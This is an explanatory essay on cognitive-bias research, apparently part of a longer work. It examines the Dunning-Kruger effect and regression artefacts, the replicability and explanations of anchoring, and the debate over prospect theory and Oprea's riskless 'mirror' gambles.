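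David Dunning defended the effect in The Psychologist in 2022, pointing out that researchers had found it among medical residents, gun owners, tournament chess players and others. That doesn't answer the objection, because regression would produce the same plot in all of these groups. *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* reports that autistic employees judged themselves more accurately than non-autistic employees did, and argues in defence of the effect that a statistical artefact would have affected both groups equally. But noisier estimates regress more, so an artefact can differ in size between two groups whose estimates aren't equally noisy.

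### Tests that don't use quarters

A better test is to look for patterns that regression wouldn't produce. If poor performers have less insight than others, their self-estimates should be more scattered. The line relating self-estimates to ability should also be nearly flat among poor performers and steeper among good ones, because people with less insight respond less to differences in their own performance.

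Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for both patterns in 929 people who rated their own intelligence and then took an intelligence test. They found neither. The self-ratings were about equally scattered at all levels of intelligence, and the line relating them to test scores was almost perfectly straight.

The philosopher Avram Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objects to how they converted the ratings. Participants marked one of 25 boxes, and the researchers turned these into IQ scores from 40 to 160 in equal steps. A mark in box 20 became an IQ of 135, which is higher than that of 99 per cent of people. Someone who ticks box 20 more likely means "better than about 80 per cent", which is an IQ of about 112. Changing the scale in this way could make a linear relationship curved, or a curved one linear.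 Hiller admits that he doesn't know what participants had in mind, but his point applies to any test for a curve that relies on ratings without clear units.

Jansen and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people how many questions they had got right. They gave the 1999 grammar and logic questions to much larger online samples, with 3,515 and 3,543 people in the final analyses, and compared two mathematical models. In both models, people judge whether each of their answers was right and use Bayes' rule to combine these judgements with what they already believed about their ability. Even people who judge every answer correctly will then estimate scores too close to their prior expectation. As a result, low scorers overestimate their scores and high scorers underestimate theirs, even though everyone is reasoning sensibly.

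The models differ only in how often people misjudge an answer. In the first, this error rate is the same for everyone, while in the second it is higher for people with lower scores, as the dual-burden theory implies. The second model fitted better on both tests. For logic, its estimated error rate was 50 per cent for someone with no correct answers, which is no better than tossing a coin, and 35 per cent for someone with a perfect score. For grammar, the rates were 45 and 35 per cent.

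The evidence for the second model is statistically strong, but its predictions are only slightly better. It reduced their squared error by about 1 per cent for grammar and 1.6 per cent for logic, although most of that error comes from differences between people with the same score, which neither model is meant to explain. When Jansen and colleagues grouped the same data into quarters, the two models were almost impossible to tell apart. So the famous plot could not have settled the question, however many people took part. Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, also concludes that any real effect is negligible and limited to a small part of the population.

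In *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025) found a somewhat larger effect in a study that has followed people born in Britain in one week of 1970. They combined 18 tests that 4,429 of these people took between the ages of 5 and 16, and compared the results with their answers to questions such as whether they were clever or good at mathematics. A straight line explained 25.0 per cent of the variation in self-ratings, and a curve explained 27.6 per cent. Ability made much less difference to self-ratings among the least able than among the most able, as the theory predicts. Women rated themselves lower than equally able men, but the curve had about the same shape for both. Combining so many tests reduces the noise that causes regression, but most of the self-rating questions offered only two or three possible answers, so Hiller's worry about scales applies here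 too.

### Less insight without more confidence

McIntosh and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer instead of asking them to estimate their total score. In the study, 537 British adults judged 30 statements about viruses and probability to be true or false (one of the false ones was a version of the gambler's fallacy) and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. The best performers were clearly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The worst performers were about equally confident either way, so they were worse at spotting their own mistakes. But they were also less confident overall. The average rating, with right and wrong answers given equal weight, rose from about 2.0 for the lowest scorer to 2.7 for the highest.

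People who were more sceptical about Covid and vaccines knew slightly less than others and were slightly less confident, contrary to the common idea that ignorant people are overconfident. PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* describes a similar result from Hall and Smith, whose students recognised that they knew little about politics.

Someone can be less confident than an expert and still be overconfident. The lowest scorer in the British study got 28 per cent of the true-or-false questions right, which is worse than guessing, so even a rating of "a little confident" was too high. Confidence ratings in words can't show how large this kind of error is.

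Two parts of the 1999 claim survive. Poor performers overestimate their results on average, and they are somewhat worse than others at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. This difficulty explains only a small part of their overestimation. The popular version, in which ignorant people are more confident than experts, has little support even in the original paper. In all three tests in the first table, the top quarter ranked themselves higher than the bottom quarter did.

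### Causes of death

Regression can also create an apparent bias in judgements that aren't about oneself. In a 1978 study, Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues asked people how many Americans die each year from various causes. People seemed to overestimate rare causes, such as botulism, and underestimate common ones, such as heart disease.

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, predicted the actual number of deaths from people's estimates, rather than the estimates from the actual number. This reversed the pattern, so that people seemed to underestimate rare causes of death and overestimate common ones.

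An invented example shows how the same answers can support both conclusions. In it, a typical cause of death kills 1,000 people a year, and estimates are neither too high nor too low overall. On a scale of powers of ten, the estimates and true figures are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.7.

| Starting point | Typical result | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|
| Causes that kill 10 people | People estimate about 40 | Rare causes overestimated |
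| Causes that kill 100,000 people | People estimate about 25,000 | Common causes underestimated |
| Causes that people put at 10 deaths | The true number is about 40 | Rare causes underestimated |
| Causes that people put at 100,000 deaths | The true number is about 25,000 | Common causes overestimated |

Both analyses are correct, but they answer different questions, and neither shows that people's minds distort small or large risks. Hertwig and colleagues also compared four explanations of how people judge which of two risks kills more people. Two did well and were almost equally accurate. One was a version of availability, in which people rely on the cases they can recall. In the other, people have a rough sense of how often each risk kills, and their estimates regress toward the average.

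Reversing the analysis is a useful check on other biases too. If people doubled every number, their estimates would look too high whichever way a researcher sorted them. The better-than-average effect passes this check, because an average self-ranking at the 65th percentile is too high however researchers group people. The Dunning–Kruger pattern fails it, because if researchers sorted students by self-rating instead of by score, the most overconfident group would almost certainly be the students who rated themselves highest, and many of them would be good at the test.

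## Anchoring and the tests of which effects replicate

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just considered. Regression toward the mean can't produce this effect, because experimenters randomly assign people to see a high or a low number. Psychologists have replicated anchoring in hundreds of experiments, so it is a good starting point for asking how many of the named biases replicate.

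Tversky and Kahneman described the best-known anchoring experiment in their 1974 article. They spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the gap.

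Most later experiments keep the two questions, a comparison followed by an estimate, but do without the wheel. In 1995 Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed a simple measure of the result, the anchoring index. It is the difference between the two groups' average estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. For the wheel, using the medians,

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{45 - 25}{65 - 10} = \frac{20}{55} \approx 0.36.$$

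An anchoring index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates ended up as far apart as the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman asked Berkeley students about 15 quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest, and the index averaged about one half. They chose the anchors using estimates from a separate group who had seen none, setting the low anchor so that about 15 per cent of those estimates fell below it and the high anchor so that about 15 per cent fell above it. The choice matters because an absurdly high anchor makes the index small even if it moves people's answers a long way.

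### How well the basic effect replicates

Researchers who repeat these experiments usually report Cohen's *d* instead. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary within a group. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.8 means a random person from the high-anchor group has a 71 per cent chance of giving a higher estimate than a random person from the low-anchor group. With a *d* of 2, the chance is 92 per cent.

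The first very large test came from Many Labs, a series of projects in which dozens of laboratories run the same experiments. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested 6,344 people in 36 samples and included four of the 1995 questions. Effect sizes (*d*) ranged from 1.17 for the distance from San Francisco to New York to 2.42 for the number of babies born each day in the United States. All four effects were statistically significant in every sample.

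These figures are larger than the original 0.93, but they aren't really comparable with it, because the original is an average over all 15 questions and was calculated differently. Klein and colleagues also dropped the comparison question and told people, for example, that Everest was taller than 2,000 feet or that it was shorter than 45,500 feet. Someone who would have guessed 50,000 feet learns from the second statement that the guess is too high and should lower it. Few people would have guessed beyond either anchor, though, so the information in these statements can't explain most of such a large effect.

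In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten (2026) pooled 2,601 effect sizes from the published research, 1,280 of which compared a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was 0.825 on a scale almost identical to *d*, and it stayed large after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Chance could explain almost none of the variation between results, so the average is little help in predicting the effect of any particular anchor.

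Anchoring effects also reveal little about any particular person. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that psychologists can't reliably measure who is more susceptible. A person who is strongly influenced by one anchor may barely respond to the next.

### Numbers in passing, and prices

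In the standard experiment, people have to think about the anchor. In 2008 Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported that a number seen only in passing has a similar effect, so people will pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors* records two failed replications of this effect and no successful ones. In one of them, part of the second Many Labs project, the effect size fell from *d* = 0.30 to 0.04, which was indistinguishable from zero.

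The other was by Shanks and colleagues (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* In three studies, they found no significant effect of incidental numbers but a robust effect of ordinary anchors, so their methods could evidently detect anchoring. They suggest that anchoring occurs only when people have to think explicitly about the number. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021), a blog post that reanalyses the earlier studies, finds signs of publication bias and estimates that the true effect is very small or zero.

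The evidence on prices is more mixed. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported in 2003 that arbitrary numbers can change what people are willing to pay. In their most famous study, American students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, said whether they would pay that much for goods such as a box of chocolates, and then bid on them. Students with high digits bid more. Collins reports in *Replicating anchoring effects* that when Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure, they found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries.

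Another team reran one of the 2003 studies and reported that it failed to replicate. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the team had misread its results, which were entirely consistent with the old ones. Across 53 studies of what people will pay or accept, the average anchoring effect is moderate, and smaller than the early reports suggested. Arbitrary numbers probably do affect these prices, but by much less than the story about social security numbers implies.

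Schley and Weingarten found that random anchors in general have smaller effects, or none. This is awkward for the way psychologists introduce anchoring, because their standard demonstration uses a wheel of fortune to show that people are swayed by numbers that tell them nothing. Without a wheel, a participant may reasonably suspect that the experimenter chose the number for a reason. Gigerenzer made a similar point about Linda's description. Some of the average effect may therefore come from people treating the anchor as a hint, which is a mistake only if the anchor tells them nothing about the answer.

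### The Many Labs projects

Anchoring replicated most strongly of the 13 effects tested in the first Many Labs project. Ten of the 13 replicated consistently, one replicated weakly and two did not replicate. The table gives some of the results.

| Effect | Original *d* | Many Labs *d* | Samples with a significant effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, four questions | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 100% |
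| Gain and loss framing: describing the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost changes people's choices | 1.13 | 0.60 | 86% |
| Retrospective gambler's fallacy: after seeing three sixes, people assume the dice had been rolled many times before | 0.69 | 0.61 | 83% |
| Sunk costs: people are keener to go to a freezing football match if they paid for the ticket | 0.23 | 0.27 | 50% |
| Imagined contact: picturing a chat with a member of another group makes people more willing to meet one | 0.86 | 0.13 | 11% |
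| Flag priming: seeing the American flag makes Americans more conservative | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0% |
| Currency priming: a faint picture of money makes people more supportive of the social system | 0.80 | −0.02 | 3% |

The sunk-cost result shows why one failed replication proves little. The effect is clear in the combined data, but it was not statistically significant in half the samples. A laboratory that splits 100 participants into two groups has about a one in four chance of detecting an effect size of 0.27. The flag and currency results are stronger evidence against an effect, because the average was almost exactly zero across thousands of participants.

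In this project, Klein and colleagues found that differences between samples, such as the place or the participants, which psychologists often blame for a failed replication, accounted for almost none of the variation in effect size. It mattered little whether people took part online or in a laboratory, in the United States or elsewhere. The exceptions were mostly the largest effects. Anchoring varied between samples, perhaps because some knew more than others about Chicago or Everest.

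The second project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), was less encouraging. It repeated 28 findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen gave a significant result in the original direction, or 14 by a stricter standard, and the median effect size (*d*) fell from 0.60 to 0.15. The false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their choices, replicated easily. The finding that thinking about heat makes people more likely to believe in global warming did not replicate, even though the original researchers had helped check the experiments beforehand, according to *Psychology's Replication Crisis Is Running Out of Excuses*.

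In 2015, between these two projects, the Reproducibility Project repeated 100 published findings from across psychology. Only 36 per cent of the replications were significant, and the average correlation was half that of the original studies. Critics argued that the replicators had used poor methods. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2020) tested this by taking ten of the replications whose design the original researchers had criticised, revising them with expert advice, and running them again in several laboratories. Even with the improved methods, the median correlation was 0.05, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

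Most of the famous failures to replicate are priming effects, in which a cue that people barely notice changes what they think or do. FORRT's *Reversals & Replications* lists elderly priming, the reported finding that people walk more slowly after reading about old age, as "reversed". Few of these effects belong on a list of cognitive biases, because there is usually no correct response to compare them with. For example, there is no correct walking speed. Incidental anchoring does belong on the list, but it resembles priming more than it resembles the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

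### Feldman's replications of classic judgement studies

Gilad Feldman, a psychologist then at the University of Hong Kong, has led the largest series of replications specifically on judgement and decision making. He had his students repeat classic studies as coursework, with the plans registered in advance. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues' replication of the Linda experiments came from this team.

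In an early count, *Mass Pre-Registered Replications Project of Classic Findings in Judgment and Decision-Making*, Feldman (2019) listed 23 successful replications, 3 partly successful, 6 inconclusive and 7 probably unsuccessful, a success rate of 59 per cent. In the newest, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) report over 120 completed replications. They give a success rate only for 28 studies begun in 2019 and 2020, of which 16, or 57 per cent, succeeded.

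Each of these replications had at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Small samples are therefore unlikely to explain the 12 failures, unless the original studies greatly exaggerated the effects. Researchers who bet on the outcomes beforehand expected about 70 per cent of the replications to succeed.

Chandrashekar and colleagues don't report how much the effects shrank, because some of the original articles didn't give enough information to calculate an effect size. The success rate is also less clear-cut than it looks, because success in eight of the 28 cases depended on how many of several tests were significant, and for some studies the team's overall verdict differed from the one recorded here. The Linda replication, which had a mixed outcome, is similarly hard to classify.

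### What the success rates leave out

The 57 per cent success rate doesn't show that about 140 of the 245 or so entries on Wikipedia's list are real, because nobody has drawn a random sample from that list. Even if the 28 studies were a random sample, their success rate would be compatible with anything from about 39 to 73 per cent for the whole list.

Feldman chose his studies mainly for their influence, and half of the 28 had more than about 1,000 citations. The first Many Labs project needed experiments that were short, simple and easy to run in a web browser, and the team included some they already knew to be reliable. Biases that appear only after months of experience, or in a meeting, were unlikely to be chosen. The *Replication Database* pairs 1,239 original findings with replications, but it too contains only studies that somebody chose to repeat.

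The choice of which effects to test can greatly change the replication rate. In another project, social scientists traded on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. Of the 12 they considered most likely to replicate, 83 per cent did, compared with 33 per cent of the 12 they considered least likely. The rate also depends on how success is defined. A large set of replications across the social and behavioural sciences, published in April 2026, had success rates from 29 to 75 per cent under thirteen criteria.

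A direct replication also tests only one version of an effect. In *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, a commentary on the first Many Labs project, Monin and Oppenheimer ask researchers to use several versions of each problem, because a result from one story or question may not extend to others. The project's four anchoring questions support this advice. The effect was twice as large for the question about babies as for the one about the distance to New York, so using only one of them would have given a misleading idea of the size of the effect.

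More seriously, a replication repeats the original experiment's mistakes. The Dunning–Kruger plot replicates reliably, although regression produces most of it, and anyone who reran the 1985 basketball study with the same statistics would have had the same bias against finding a hot hand. A replication also can't show that researchers judged the answers against the wrong norm. It usually keeps the original format as well. In this field, Lejarraga and Hertwig found, that means a written question without feedback. So a successful replication shows that people will give the same answers again under the same conditions, but not whether those answers are errors.

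### Stopping early on purpose

In two papers from 2018, Falk Lieder, Tom Griffiths and colleagues argued that anchoring may result from using time well. Their theory is an example of resource rationality, the view that many biases result from making the best use of limited time and computing power. In their model, a person starts from the anchor and improves the estimate in steps. Each step takes time, and later steps help less than earlier ones.

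Suppose the anchor is 100 units from the truth, each step halves the remaining error, and taking a step is as undesirable as 10 units of error.

| Steps | Remaining error | Cost of the steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 30 | 42.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 40 | 46.25 |

The total is lowest after three steps, because a fourth would reduce the error by 6.25 units but add 10 for the extra step. After three steps, the estimate is still 12.5 units from the true value, always on the side of the anchor. A psychologist who compared the two would correctly record a bias, even though the person was right to stop.

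The theory predicts that people will adjust less when the penalty for taking time is higher, and more when the penalty for errors is higher. Lieder and colleagues tested this with a new task that controlled what participants knew and varied the two penalties separately. Both predictions held, whether people came up with the anchor themselves or were given it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, object that the task was so unlike the usual experiments that it is hard to tell whether the effect was anchoring.

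Röseler and colleagues ran four studies with 898 people, assuming that less time to adjust should mean more anchoring. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either half or double the true figure. Estimates averaged about 1,570 kilometres longer after high hints than after low ones, but a two-minute limit didn't significantly increase the gap. This wasn't a strong test, because people with the limit answered faster but didn't report feeling more hurried. A better test used some of the 1995 questions and gave half of the 368 participants 7 seconds for each answer. Those with the deadline took about 4 seconds on average, and the others took about 10. Both groups showed strong anchoring, and the deadline made no significant difference. In the other two studies, which used more unusual tasks, anchoring itself mostly disappeared.

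Studies disagree on whether distraction increases anchoring. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, with 1,968 participants, found that giving people something else to think about increased it, as the theory predicts. In *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues repeated earlier experiments and found no such increase.

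People probably stop so far from the truth because they don't know enough about redwoods or rivers for more thinking to help, and in that case they aren't stopping to save effort. A defender of the theory can reply that a deadline matters only if it interrupts people before they would have stopped anyway, and that four seconds may be plenty if each step takes a fraction of a second. Röseler and colleagues admit that they can't completely exclude this. But steps that quick would also take very little effort, so it is hard to see why anyone would sensibly stop that far from the truth to avoid a few more.

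The idea of adjustment still has some support. When experimenters asked people in a price negotiation to report every step, the steps all went in one direction and became smaller, much as in the table. The evidence is weaker for one of the main rival explanations, that considering an anchor brings to mind facts consistent with it. FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge* records a failure to replicate a key result behind that explanation.

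The most common objection to resource rationality is that a theorist can choose the penalty for each step of thinking to fit any bias. In the example, stopping with an error of 12.5 is right if the penalty is between 6.25 and 12.5. If people had stopped with an error of 50 instead, a penalty between 25 and 50 would have made that right too, and if they hadn't moved from the anchor at all, any penalty above 50 would have made that right. Unless somebody measures the penalty independently, no bias could show the theory to be wrong.

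Lieder and colleagues partly avoided this by setting the penalties for time and error themselves. However, any theory in which effort reduces anchoring predicts the same directions of effect. To show that people stop adjusting at the best moment, and don't merely respond to incentives, an experimenter would also have to know how much effort the thinking itself takes. The evidence on incentives is also mixed. Tversky and Kahneman's payments should have led to a few extra steps of adjustment but apparently didn't, although Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects in studies that offered rewards.

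The theory also explains when people stop adjusting better than it explains why they start from a number on a wheel of fortune. Starting from their own rough guess would often remove much of the error with almost no extra effort. Perhaps people who have just compared the answer with 65 find it easier to start there than to think of another number, but nobody has measured that difference in effort either.

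## Choices about risk and the part played by complexity

Researchers who study gambles also disagree about how much of people's behaviour comes from avoiding effort. Mistakes are harder to identify in their work because a choice between two gambles, unlike a question about Everest, has no right answer. Some people like risk more than others, which isn't a mistake. Economists therefore look for pairs of choices that contradict each other whatever the person's tastes, and call these pairs anomalies.

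The norm is expected utility theory. It assumes that a person gives every outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, then multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability and picks the option with the highest total. The utilities can be almost anything, so someone who turns down every risky bet may still satisfy the theory.

### The Allais pair

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous anomaly in 1953. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) gives a version with two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Allais expected people to choose the certain $1 million in the first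 case and the gamble on $5 million in the second.

To see the contradiction, imagine that someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: certain million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| First choice: gamble | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| Second choice: 11% chance of $1m | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| Second choice: 10% chance of $5m | $0 | $5m | $0 |

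Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options, so they give no reason to prefer either. Without that column the two choices are identical. In terms of utilities, taking the certain million means that

$$0.11\,u(\$1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(\$5\text{m}) + 0.01\,u(\$0),$$

and trying for the $5 million in the second choice means the reverse. No set of utilities allows both.

The pattern is less common than its fame suggests. Mullainathan and Rambachan cite a meta-analysis of experiments with real money, in which only 16 per cent of respondents showed it. They also cite an online experiment on the closely related common ratio effect. People who show this effect prefer a certain prize to a larger but riskier one, then switch when the chances of winning each prize are cut by the same proportion. In the experiment, 15.6 per cent of respondents switched in the expected direction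 and 12.9 per cent in the opposite one. Careless answers would produce switches in both directions, so much of the 15.6 per cent may be noise.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between gambles. It changes expected utility theory in two ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and they don't weight outcomes by their exact probabilities.

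In their 1992 version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman estimated the value of gaining or losing $x$ dollars as

$$v(\text{gain of } x) = x^{0.88}, \qquad v(\text{loss of } x) = -2.25\,x^{0.88}.$$

The exponent makes each extra dollar matter slightly less than the one before. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for losses to count for more than equal gains. For a simple gamble that pays either a prize or nothing, people multiply the value of the prize by a weight that depends on its probability $p$:

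$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 1, the weight is just the probability. Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for gains was 0.61, which gives these weights:

| Probability | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Falling from certainty to 99 per cent therefore costs about 0.09 in weight, while falling from 11 to 10 per cent costs about 0.009. This is the theory's explanation of the Allais pair: the 1 per cent chance of nothing looms large next to a certain million and hardly matters in the second choice. (The 1992 numbers still aren't enough to make the certain million the better option. Tversky and Kahneman estimated them from gambles over a few hundred dollars, and extra money presumably loses its appeal faster in the millions.)

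The formulas also imply that people value a 10 per cent chance of $25 at about $3.70, although it pays $2.50 on average, and a 90 per cent chance at about $17, although it pays $22.50 on average. The formulas therefore predict that people will take risks for unlikely gains and avoid them for likely ones. With losses, people do the opposite, avoiding the risk of an unlikely loss but gambling to escape a likely one. Tversky and Kahneman called this the fourfold pattern.

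Prospect theory can also explain framing effects, because gains and losses depend on a reference point. Tversky and Kahneman asked people about a disease expected to kill 600. When they offered one programme that would save 200 people and another with a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72 per cent chose the first. When they described the same programmes by the number who would die, 78 per cent chose the gamble. Part of the difference may come from incomplete wording, since "200 people will be saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400. Later experimenters have found that the effect weakens or disappears when they state both how many people would be saved and how many would die.

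The basic choices replicate well. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 94 per cent of the results held up, though some were weaker than before. The study used the same written questions about imaginary money, so it confirms what people choose but doesn't show why they choose it.

The evidence for loss aversion is more disputed. In 2018 the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker reviewed the literature and concluded that, on balance, the evidence does not show losses to be "any more impactful than gains", a line Gigerenzer quotes. They argued that much of the supposed evidence has other explanations. For example, people who refuse to swap a mug for a pen of equal value may dread losing the mug, or they may just see no reason to trade.

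Kellen Mrkva and colleagues replied in 2020 with data from 17,720 people. They found loss aversion in all five samples, but less of it among people who were better educated or knew more about what they were choosing. Alexander Brown and colleagues later combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses count for about twice as much as gains on average. These results make it hard to deny that people behave as if losses weigh more, at least in experiments with gambles, but they don't show that people would still do so if they fully understood the gamble.

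### Gambles with the risk removed

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, the economist Ryan Oprea (2024) showed people sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 were empty. Sometimes the set was a lottery, which paid the participant the contents of one box opened at random. At other times it was what Oprea called a mirror, which paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100, or exactly $22.50 for this set.

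A mirror involves no risk, so attitudes to risk can't affect what it is worth. This one is worth $22.50, and anyone who accepts less loses money. Each participant valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors, in random order, by choosing between the boxes and a series of fixed amounts. Ten of the 12 involved only gains or only losses of $25. The other two tested loss aversion by measuring how large a possible gain participants needed to make up for an even chance of losing $10 or $15.

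With lotteries, people showed the usual fourfold pattern, and losses counted one and a half to two times as much as gains. With mirrors, the fourfold pattern was 97 per cent as strong and loss aversion 80 per cent as strong. Some people refused mirrors that could only have made them money, such as the mirror of an even chance of winning $14 or losing $10, which pays $2 for certain.

People who showed the prospect-theory pattern more strongly with lotteries also tended to show it more strongly with mirrors (a correlation of 0.62). If the pattern came from preferences about risk, people would show it with lotteries but not with mirrors, and only 14 per cent of participants did so.

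Oprea concludes that the pattern comes largely from complexity, meaning the effort or difficulty of working out what something is worth. Hard sums don't seem to be the main problem, because the results barely changed when he used four boxes instead of 100 and, in some tasks, prizes of $20 instead of $25. He suspects that people avoid the effort of setting up the problem and make a rough estimate instead. The pattern was stronger among people who answered quickly, gave different answers to a repeated question, or doubted their choices. Rough estimates tend towards the middle of the scale, as they do in problems about rare diseases, so people overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones.

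This matters for policy as well as theory. Expensive insurance against a broken phone serves people well if they truly hate small losses, but they would be better off without it if they have merely misjudged what it is worth. Oprea allows that tastes may play a part. In a version with students and rewards five times as large, loss aversion was only 54 per cent as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, so some of it may be a real preference.

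### Whether people understood the mirrors

In a comment on Oprea's article, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argue that his participants were confused. Participants answered four questions about a lottery just before they valued the lotteries, and four about a mirror just before they valued the mirrors. Of the participants, 75 per cent got at least one of the eight questions wrong. Among the other 25 per cent, the typical person valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

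Other answers also suggest confusion. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 21 per cent of Oprea's participants gave incoherent values, such as paying more for a 10 per cent chance of $25 than for a 90 per cent chance. About 3 per cent did so in earlier studies by other researchers. Some participants probably thought the mirrors were lotteries. Others may have answered without thinking, which Simonsohn points out can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will usually overvalue a mirror worth $2.50 and undervalue one worth $22.50.

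Oprea (2025) answered in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the critics had changed the statistic as well as the sample, using medians where he had used means. Even among people who made no errors on the questions, the mean values of mirrors still differed from the correct ones in the direction of prospect theory, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors was about as strong as before. He also said that the questions were meant to teach people the rules. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before going on, and the error rate for mirrors fell by more than half between the first question and the last.

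The choice between mean and median matters a great deal here. Suppose that nine people in ten value the $2.50 mirror correctly and the tenth answers at random. The median is $2.50, but the mean is about $3.50, because a random answer averages $12.50. Oprea reports that about three-quarters of the errors went in the direction of prospect theory, but random answers would lean that way too, so his data can't easily separate a mental shortcut from inattention. He might reply that inattention is one way of avoiding complexity, which would make the disagreement partly about terminology.

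Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) have since tested the main criticism in a much larger study, *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, which included several experiments and more than 4,000 people. One experiment, with 1,200 people, followed Oprea's design closely but used coloured tickets in a bag and asked people to choose between two options instead of stating prices. Half the participants also saw a reminder that the riskless tasks involved no risk. The table shows how often people chose the simple option, which paid a single stated amount. Someone who always took the option with the higher average payment would choose the simple option half the time.

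| Group | Simple option chosen, real gambles | Simple option chosen, riskless versions |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 78% | 60% |
| Reminder that there is no risk | 76% | 53% |
| Some errors on comprehension questions | 75% | 58% |
| No errors on comprehension questions | 81% | 49% |

When people knew that there was no risk, their apparent caution nearly disappeared in the riskless tasks and stayed just as strong in the real gambles. The bottom two rows also count against Oprea's reply. If errors on the questions merely identified people who weren't trying, those people should have been more cautious than others with real gambles too, and they were slightly less so. (In Oprea's own data, they did show more of the prospect-theory pattern with lotteries, so the two studies disagree on this.)

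The complexity explanation could still be right, though. Even with the reminder, people chose the lower-paying option in 27 per cent of the riskless tasks, although those mistakes didn't look much like caution. The study tested caution over small bets and the common ratio effect, whereas Oprea tested the fourfold pattern and loss aversion. People may also be more likely to guess roughly when they put a price on something than when they choose between two options.

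Risk can also make a choice harder. Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they lacked full confidence in their choices between gambles, and in half the cases the main reason was that they couldn't know what they would receive. Enke and Graeber (2026) repeated this survey for *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* and added a question. Of those who gave that reason, 74 per cent said that not knowing the outcome made them unsure which option was best for them. If so, taking the risk out of a gamble also removes some of the difficulty, and an experiment that compares gambles with riskless versions of them can't fully separate a dislike of risk from a dislike of hard choices.

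### Anomalies found by machine

Allais found his anomaly by intuition, and most later researchers also relied on intuition. Machine learning offers another way to find anomalies. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reports that fairly generic machine-learning models had already beaten psychological theories at predicting choices between gambles, in a contest that supplied only 210 pairs of gambles for training.

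In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a far larger set of 13,006 choice problems. They generated the problems at random to cover as many kinds of gamble as possible, whereas earlier researchers had usually picked problems to make a point. The 14,711 online workers who took part each answered 20 problems five times, making over a million decisions in total. Enke and Graeber used these repeated answers to show that people contradict themselves more often when a gamble's possible payments are further apart.

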